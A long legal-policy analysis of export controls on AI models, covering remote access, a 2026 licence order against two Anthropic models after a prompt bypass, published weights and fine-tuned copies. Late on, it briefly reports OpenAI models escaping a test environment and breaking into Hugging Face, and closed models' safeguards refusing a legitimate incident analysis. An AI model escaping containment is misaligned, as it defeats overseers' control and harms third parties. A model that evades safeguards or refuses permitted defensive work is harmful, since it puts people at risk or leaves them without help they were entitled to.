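If the laboratory skipped the export licence, the ministries would have trouble noticing the transfer, but the payment from Singapore would be easier to see. For solar technology, the spokesperson said that exporters need the licence to complete foreign-exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities. If the same practice applies to models, a bank in Shanghai may ask for the licence when the payment arrives. That check would do little about transfers made without payment between researchers or between two parts of the same company.

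The Chinese laboratory would need an export licence for a deal with an ordinary commercial customer in a friendly country, solely because its model has more than 2 trillion parameters, while an American, French or British developer would not need one for the same deal.

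## Whether remote access to a model is an export

Most people who use a closed model never receive a copy of it. If someone in Toronto sends a question to a model hosted on a server in Virginia, the question and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay on the server.

Companies sell closed models mainly through remote access. If providing that access is an export, a government that can require a licence for the weights can also cut off foreign users of the service. Since 2009 BIS had told cloud companies that this kind of service was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated it as one, and Anthropic took two of its models offline worldwide.

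### What BIS told cloud companies

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power falls outside the export regulations, reasoning that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. If the provider also sends the customer unpublished software or technical instructions, that is an export. The provider is not normally the exporter when a customer abroad exports the results, and it does not have to ask about customers' nationality.

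The reply included a reservation about a separate rule, which requires Americans to get a licence before they knowingly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The rule covers services as well as exports, and "knowingly" includes being aware of a high probability that they are doing so. A provider that realised a customer was very probably using its chatbot to develop a nerve agent would therefore need a licence to keep serving that customer. In 2021 BIS extended the rule to support for military intelligence in several countries, including China and Russia.

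In 2011 BIS concluded that a provider does not make a deemed export when one of its foreign server administrators sees a customer's controlled files, because the provider is not the exporter of those files. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) observed that the two opinions covered a limited range of situations and left the burden of compliance on customers. DeButts (2014), a lawyer summarising BIS's position for software companies, likewise wrote that the provider is not the exporter when its users start a transfer.

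The third opinion concerns the service most similar to a chatbot. A company had asked about an online store whose customers run programs on the store's servers instead of downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that this involves no export of software, even when a foreign government uses listed encryption software, since foreign users only send in their data and get processed data back. The agency considered what was transferred, not what the user could do. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of Adobe Photoshop, which works the same for a foreign user on an American server as it would on the user's own computer, apart from a slight lag.

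BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in this situation but did not explain when. The remark makes sense if the data returned are themselves controlled, as a missile design would be.

An advisory opinion answers one company's question based on the facts that company supplies, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. But Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on the three opinions and that BIS keeps them on its website.

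A 2016 BIS rule on deemed exports supports the same conclusion. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a release must reveal the technology to the foreign person. A brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of accessing the technology inside it.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one, and their report reached the government.

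On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He expressly included deemed exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence.

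A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The requirement therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

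Lutnick cited two legal powers:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

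An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. According to the same report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick named the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

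Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how letters of this kind have regularly been used against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the facts rather than the legal theory. The company said it had seen only a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that if recalling a model over such a finding became the general standard, nearly all new releases by every leading developer would stop. Later tests supported part of this account. Anthropic reported that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could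 reproduce the exploit.

The administration gave a different account. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response for a loss of trust. The department has not published its evidence, so outsiders can check Anthropic's claim about other models more easily than the government's claim about the danger.

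The shutdown also cut off friendly users, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions.

### The exemption, the withdrawal and the lawsuit

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the requirement for Mythos only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed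 offline, presumably because it was the publicly available version.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Lutnick attached to the withdrawal:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

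Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick did not define a breach or provide for a hearing or appeal. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

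Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, had already sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that a law protecting the free flow of "informational materials" covered the model and its answers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the letter are those of an interested party.

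The legal question therefore went unanswered, and BIS has not given up the power. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). When asked what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

### Testing the government's argument

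The Commerce Department has not published its legal reasoning. Put together from the letter and from what lawyers have written about it, the best case for requiring a licence would run like this:

1. The model is technology, so the regulations apply to it.
2. Letting a foreign person use the model releases that technology, which makes it an export.
3. There is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it, so BIS may require a licence.

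Classifying the model as technology is the easiest step to defend. Weights may well count as technology, and 4E091 was still in the published regulations when Lutnick wrote. However, he named the models rather than their weights, and he did not name any product for which they are necessary. The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that the regulations might not cover Fable because it was software that Anthropic had distributed widely. That argument seems weak, because none of the very large number of people who could use Fable could obtain the model file.

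The argument for export control is weakest for remote access, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Reclassifying the model does not help the government much. If the model is technology, the deemed-export rule requires a release that reveals it, and an answer does not reveal the weights. If the model is software, the rule covers only source code, and under the 2014 opinion, using software on an American server is not an export of it.

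The government could reply that the cloud opinions dealt with ordinary programs, whereas a chatbot that guides someone through an attack on a computer network is more like a consultant, and a consultant who gives controlled advice to a foreigner exports technology. This is a good argument about particular answers, but the letter covered all foreign use, including requests for help with a spreadsheet as well as requests for an exploit. Rozenshtein thinks that some answers could count as technology, but he points out that a ban on all foreign use would need a further, preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous answers.

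Remote access might also amount to a transfer if a developer can collect enough of a model's answers to pass on much of its ability to a new model trained on them, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares these answers to object code, which stays outside the deemed-export rule even though a skilled person can recover source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly, particularly for the great majority of users, who ask far too few questions to distil anything.

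The facts help the government more on the risk of diversion. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. An intelligence officer in Beijing can also open an account through a front company in a third country, which is a reason not to limit the requirement to China and Russia. But the power Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented. "Diversion" is also a strange word for this kind of access, because the officer uses the model without it ever leaving the provider's servers.

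The emerging-technology power does not depend on military intelligence, but the statute requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public-notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. Four House members from both parties asked in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler's testimony suggests that the interagency part did not happen. This power also controls only exports and transfers, so the difficulty about remote access remains.

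Parts of the letter may still be lawful. Anthropic's foreign researchers who work directly with the weights probably receive technology, and copying the model to a data centre in Frankfurt would be an export of the file, whoever used it afterwards. On the published rules, BIS had a reasonable case for requiring a licence in those situations, but a weak one for cutting off a Canadian who uses the model through a website.

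Other powers might have suited remote use better. The rule on Americans' support for weapons programmes and military intelligence covers services, so BIS could have applied it without calling access an export, but it is limited to particular uses and users. US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. However, sanctions law contains the exemption for informational materials that Legion relied on, and the Treasury, which administers it, has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary list entry in a holding category, 0Y521, once it knows which technical features concern it. Other developers could then at least see whether the control applied to them.

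### The November control on data centres

On 19 November 2026, BIS removed 4E091 and, in the same rule, added a control on chips used for remote computing. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may rent them in another country, a problem that the 2009 opinion left open and the new control addresses.

BIS did not declare the rental service an export. It controls the chips instead. As Morrison Foerster describes the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in the world if it knows two things about their use:

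- They will be in a data centre that provides computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The amount provided exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

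- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 chips is small by the standards of large developers. At the working speed assumed earlier for a training run, 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, it would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold allows ordinary business computing but is far below the computing power needed to train a leading model.

BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't get round the limit simply by spreading a customer over several sites. The control also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Suppose a data centre in Norway bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to the subsidiary of a Beijing company. The rented chips come to 15.8 million units, so the change of use needs a licence. Operators that already provided this much before the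 rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

Staff at the Beijing company who send prompts to a hosted model don't rent chips or choose what runs on them, and the control does not make their use of the model an export. The words "to or for" leave some room for argument, so a provider that devoted more than 12 million units to answering Chinese companies' prompts would be wise to ask BIS. For ordinary chatbot use, the June letter went much further than the November rule does.

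### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the export regulations, a power that Lutnick assumed it already had. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending at the end of June, when the letter was already in dispute.

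Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. It is some evidence, but only one chamber had passed the bill, and legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it already exists. The wording of the present rules and BIS's opinions are better evidence for the same conclusion.

If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to argue that a model's answers release the model itself. It would still have to show that the model is an item under the regulations and choose a way to control it, since a closed model's weights are now probably EAR99. The bill is aimed at Chinese companies renting chips, but it could also give BIS a stronger legal basis for another letter like the one to Anthropic.

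### Remote access in China, the EU and the UK

China's government appears to treat remote access as BIS did before June 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports Yuyuan Tantian's view that selling access to a model through an API, website or app is not a technology export, even where the model itself falls under the draft restrictions.

This is a commentator's interpretation of a draft, and the commerce ministry could still decide otherwise. The interpretation favors Chinese developers, who can earn money from foreign customers while keeping the weights in China.

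European law could in theory reach further, because both the EU and Britain treat making software or technology available electronically to someone abroad as an export. The more natural reading is that the software or technology itself must become available, as when a colleague abroad can open a file on a shared drive, because the phrase describes another way of handing over what could be sent by email. A chatbot's user can't open the weight file, so on this reading a company doesn't export its model by offering a public chatbot. It might on a broader reading, in which the chatbot makes the model available to the world.

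The choice between these readings seldom matters for an unlisted chatbot, because only the end-use controls could apply. It would matter a good deal if a French company let foreign customers run a listed program, such as a tool for delivering intrusion software, on its server in Paris.

If the French company copies weights to its own server in the United States, it sends the file outside the EU, even if only its staff in Paris can read it. Since 2016 the American regulations have excluded some transfers and storage abroad when end-to-end encryption protects the data, but the EU's definition of export has no such exclusion. End-to-end encryption helps a company that only wants a backup, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

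| Jurisdiction | Someone abroad uses a hosted model | The provider copies the weights to its own server abroad | Other rules that can reach remote use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not an export under BIS's opinions, though Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 | Export, usually without a licence | The rule on Americans' support for weapons and military intelligence; sanctions; possibly another is-informed letter |
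| European Union | Probably not an export | Export, usually without a licence | Rules on technical assistance for weapons programmes; sanctions |
| United Kingdom | Probably not an export | Export, usually without a licence | Rules on technical assistance for weapons programmes; sanctions |
| China | Outside the draft, according to Yuyuan Tantian | Registration now if the draft covers the model; automatic licence promised later | The ministry can tell a company to register in other cases |

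## Published weights and the public-domain exemption

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the file, which remote access leaves with the provider. Export law treats publication leniently, so a developer may be free to publish weights that it would need a licence to send to a single customer.

### The wording

The American exemption is section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It covers unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Its examples of publication include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website. The current wording dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

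Published material is not subject to the EAR, so neither the end-use rules nor an is-informed letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict it.

The section has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless it meets extra conditions. Files for making certain firearms also stay under the regulations if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

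The Wassenaar lists define "in the public domain" as covering technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", as quoted in Privacy International's *Open-source software*. The EU and British dual-use lists repeat this definition. Copyright restrictions do not disqualify software, which matters because open-software developers usually keep their copyright and attach a licence. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reading by free-software advocates that no lawyer had checked, concludes that the definition seems to cover free software.

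The Wassenaar wording lacks the American phrase "to the public". It is also part of the control lists, so it does not clearly limit the catch-all controls. On a literal reading, a French engineer who emails an open model to a foreign missile bureau could still need a licence, even though the bureau could download the same file itself.

China's exemption is still a proposal. The commerce ministry's October draft would exempt AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. For new open releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences, which would let a company export more or less as soon as it reported the release. But a technology on the prohibited list cannot get a licence, so a developer presumably could not use this route for a model trained on core data.

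### Is the first upload an export?

A weight file is unpublished until its developer uploads it. Section 734.7 exempts material that "has been made available", which could be read strictly to mean that the first copy crosses the border while the file is still controlled.

American practice suggests the opposite. Under an older set of official questions and answers (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), a researcher whose planned publication will make the results public needs no licence, even to send the paper to a foreign journal's editors first. The current section keeps that rule for manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and other representations of knowledge submitted with the intention of publishing them. It would be strange to exempt the private copy sent to an editor and then require a licence for the publication itself.

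BIS might still try to stop a release by sending the developer an is-informed letter the day before. The developer could argue that the upload takes the file outside the regulations, and BIS could reply that the upload is itself an export of an unpublished item. The developer has the better argument under existing guidance, but few companies would want to test it with criminal penalties at stake.

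Whether publishing weights requires an export licence is less clear in Europe, where making an item available electronically to someone abroad counts as an export. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The paper concerned a virus on the control list, whereas no list covers a general chatbot. A laboratory would have more reason to consult the licensing authority before publishing a network built for a listed radar.

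### Why 4E091 left out open weights

BIS had a legal reason to leave open weights out of ECCN 4E091, its repealed entry for model weights. The regulations do not cover published items, so a list entry cannot control them. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the exclusion referred to section 734.7(a), so whether a model described as open qualified depended on its licence terms.

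That does not fully explain the choice, since BIS could have amended section 734.7, as it had for gun files. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the practical reason is that meaningful enforcement becomes impractical once the weights are public. BIS also gave up little control at the time, because Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

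BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

The exclusion gave foreign developers an odd influence over American law. If a Chinese laboratory had published a better model, the American closed models it surpassed would have come off the control list. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091 then, the control would probably have covered only closed models from roughly the previous six months.

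### The free-speech argument

BIS wrote the publication exemption and can narrow it. The main legal obstacle to doing so in the United States is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication, known as prior restraint.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or court review. The ruling is not a precedent, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules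 before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government may regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough, and it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

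The litigation over 3D-printed guns, recounted in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (W.D. Wash. 2019), went worse for the publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted design files for guns at the end of 2012. The State Department responded that posting them online was an export to foreign persons, the opposite of how BIS treats publication. The company sued in Texas, where the court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal because of the public interest in national security, without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

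In 2018 the government changed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and other states joined them. In November 2019 the Washington court set the permission aside on procedural rather than speech grounds, because the State Department had broken administrative law in granting it. BIS then took over control of many such files and in 2020 added the firearms exception to section 734.7.

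A weight file resembles the gun files more than it resembles Bernstein's program. The State Department had argued that anyone with a commercial 3D printer could use the files to generate a gun "automatically". Similarly, anyone with enough chips can load a weight file into an inference program and get a working model without understanding the numbers. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights by hand or reads them as they would a program to learn how a model works.

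The comparison is limited because researchers study weights directly, and because a general model has thousands of uses while a gun design has one obvious use. A court might also protect a developer's choices about how a model answers, or the right of others to receive the file. Vagle (2026) concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections. Based on the Bernstein panel's objections, these protections would include clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a court.

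BIS would have some advantages in such a case. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. BIS could model a narrow rule on the firearms exception and apply it only to weights that testing shows give a specific ability to build a weapon. Courts would be more likely to uphold that rule than a ban on publishing any model above a compute threshold.

### Four hard cases

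Suppose an American developer posts its weights on a public website, but users must click to accept a licence that forbids them to pass the file to anyone in Iran. That restricts further dissemination, so the weights arguably do not count as published. If so, the file is EAR99, and a download in Iran would be an export to an embargoed country. The restriction, though meant as a precaution, would leave the developer in a worse legal position than if it had posted the weights without it.

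Many licence terms do not have this effect. A clause that forbids using the model for weapons restricts use but not dissemination. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model with a clause that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The clause limits a commercial service, but others can still copy the file. A term that denies the licence to residents of certain countries is a less clear case. It is easier to defend under the Wassenaar definition, which has a note disregarding copyright restrictions, than under the American one, which does not.

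Whether weights shared with 500 researchers count as published depends on the terms of sharing, not the number of recipients. If the developer chose the researchers and they promised not to pass the file on, it is unpublished, and sending it to one in Paris is an export, though it normally needs no licence. American law may exempt the sharing if the recipients do fundamental research and the developer submits the weights to them intending to publish them. If the developer lets the 500 pass the file on freely, it arguably meets the Wassenaar definition at once, since that does not require availability "to the public". Under the American wording, it would not count as published until the public could get it.

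Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Neither section 734.7 nor the Wassenaar definition specifies who must make the material available, so on a plain reading a thief's upload ends the control for everyone else. It seems wrong that a thief can change a file's legal status, but keeping the control would leave large numbers of downloaders breaking the law with a file that nobody can recall. China's draft mentions open-source release and academic papers "and other means", so the ministry could refuse to treat a leak as publication.

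If a developer deletes the download page for its weights after a week, the file still "has been made available", and the people who downloaded it can keep sharing it. Common open-source licences are also irrevocable. The position would be different if nobody had downloaded the file. In the gun litigation, Defense Distributed told the Washington court that it had put its files online as soon as the government allowed it, and the judge replied that this did not change the analysis. A file's presence on the internet may therefore not protect a publisher whose permission to post it was unlawful.

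### China's interim rule and the autumn releases

China's registration duty, in force since 16 October 2026, only partly fits open releases. Licensing technology abroad triggers the duty, and an open licence fits that description quite well. But the registration form has a field for the recipient, and an open release has no particular recipient.

Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, released GLM-5.3 before the duty began. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) dates the model's release to 14 August and the publication of its weights to two weeks later. The weights were therefore already public when the ministries issued the draft, which does not cover them.

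The exemption can also cover models capable of hacking, such as GLM-5.3, which anyone can still download, despite the draft's proposed controls on AI for hacking. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 completed a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the duty began. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November.

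| Model | Announced | Weights public | Gap | Registration duty in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | 14 days | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | Yes |

The registration duty did not visibly delay Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is not publicly clear whether Moonshot registered the model or had to. The registrations reported on 22 October, the day before the model appeared, were by DeepSeek and MiniMax. *China won't stop its AI from going global* notes that DeepSeek's models were available abroad long before the company registered, so registration did not give it access to a market that had been closed.

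*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) cautions against reading Xi Jinping's July call for open source as a final decision, because in the same speech Xi asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Automatic licensing is consistent with both aims, since developers can keep publishing while officials know about each release and could later make the licence harder to get. By contrast, an American developer that publishes weights doesn't have to tell BIS anything.

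### What controls can still reach

Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, but that US export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These are stages that users must pass through and that a government can supervise.

Under the existing rules, the most obvious chokepoint is hardware. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per weight. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number of chips needed just to hold the model is:

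- 2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips

Chip controls can therefore keep a hobbyist from running the model at home, but they are much less likely to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. BIS's November limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, equivalent to about 760 H100s, would be enough to run roughly 30 copies of the model. The limit is a far greater obstacle to training a new model, so hardware controls work better against future models than against weights that are already published.

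The rule against Americans supporting foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence covers services, so an American engineer who helps a foreign missile bureau adapt an open model can break the law even though the weights are exempt. Unpublished material also remains within the regulations, so releasing one version of a model does not exempt the developer's unpublished training code, internal checkpoints or next model.

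### The American debate over Chinese open models

Most of these measures restrict exports from the United States, but the American political argument in 2026 has been largely about models coming into the country. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 to ban both the import of Chinese AI models and the export of American ones to China. The White House opposed controls on open weights at the time. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, contrasted this position with Washington's debate about a ban a year earlier.

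By July 2026 the tone had changed. Uren reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Sharma adds that the administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

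The Entity List is a poor tool for keeping a foreign model out of the United States. It requires a licence to send American-controlled items to a named company, so listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not prohibit Americans from downloading its model. Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful and notes that the restrictions Congress has passed concern the government's own purchases, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, which set a precedent on the right to receive foreign material.

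The main argument for restricting at least some models is safety. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory safety review means little if a model that fails it stays available. Uren notes that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open models and expects these models to be capable of serious hacking soon. The usual objection is that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mostly bind law-abiding American companies. A ban on hosting would still make a dangerous model less convenient to use, but the people most likely to misuse it could run it elsewhere.

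Uren opposes a general ban on foreign open models and gives a good example of how they can help defenders. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines, which kept the sensitive data in-house, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

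Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims and focus instead on the firms that provide access to models. It responds to Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had argued that open models discourage investment in frontier development. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells closed models, and Nvidia has one in the opposite view because open models run on its chips.

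Just Security proposes assessing each model separately. Most would stay open, and the riskiest, such as those that could help design biological weapons, would be available only to vetted researchers. This is more promising than a rule based on nationality, because where a model was trained does not determine how dangerous it is. But the assessment has to happen before publication, and the United States cannot impose it on laboratories in China.

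## Fine-tuned copies, distilled models and model outputs

People who obtain a weight file usually round its numbers to save memory, train the model further on their own data, average it with another model or use its answers to train a new one. If the original file needed an export licence, the exporter has to work out whether the new version needs one too.

As of December 2026, no control list in force covers the weights of general chatbots, so the problem mostly concerns specialised models, such as a network that lets a listed radar reach its controlled performance. It would also arise if BIS sent another is-informed letter, because a letter naming one model may not make clear whether it covers fine-tuned versions. Chinese developers will face it once the draft thresholds for large models become final.

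### Rounded, fine-tuned and merged copies

An exact copy of a model's weights has the same classification as the original in all four systems. US controls still apply to the copy once it is abroad, while EU and British authorities mainly control the export itself.

A quantised copy of a model contains different numbers from the original. In a simple 8-bit scheme for weights between −1 and 1, the program multiplies each weight by 127 and rounds it. A weight of 0.8 becomes 102, which the inference program reads back as about 0.803. The two files do not match byte for byte, although the models give nearly the same answers. The repealed entry 4E091 defined weights as values "learned during training", so an exporter could have tried to argue that the rounded values did not meet the definition.

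The Bureau of Industry and Security ruled out that argument for foreign-made models. A note in its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended control to foreign items "further trained or modified via post-training techniques", and gave fine-tuning and quantisation as examples. The wording is clumsy because, read alone, it could cover any small foreign model that somebody had fine-tuned. *The Parting Blow*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, more sensibly takes it to mean that further training does not change the status of weights that 4E091 already covered.

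BIS was more lenient with closed models built from open ones because it wanted users to be able to adapt open models for beneficial purposes. According to ArentFox Schiff, a company could exceed the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations if it added no more than 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could have used up to 5 × 10^25 to build a closed version without needing a licence, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

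The same 25% threshold appeared in the conditions for approved data-centre operators. Outside the 19 favoured places, these operators needed permission to train a controlled model, but they could fine-tune one if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training. But a share of compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove safeguards or teach a model to write exploits.

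These provisions lost their effect when BIS removed 4E091. For a specialised model, the better guide is now the Wassenaar lists' General Technology Note, which keeps technology under control if it is required for a listed item, even when someone applies it to an unlisted one. For example, if an engineer retrains a radar network to count birds, the new file probably needs a licence only if it still lets the listed radar reach its controlled performance, which the engineer would have to test.

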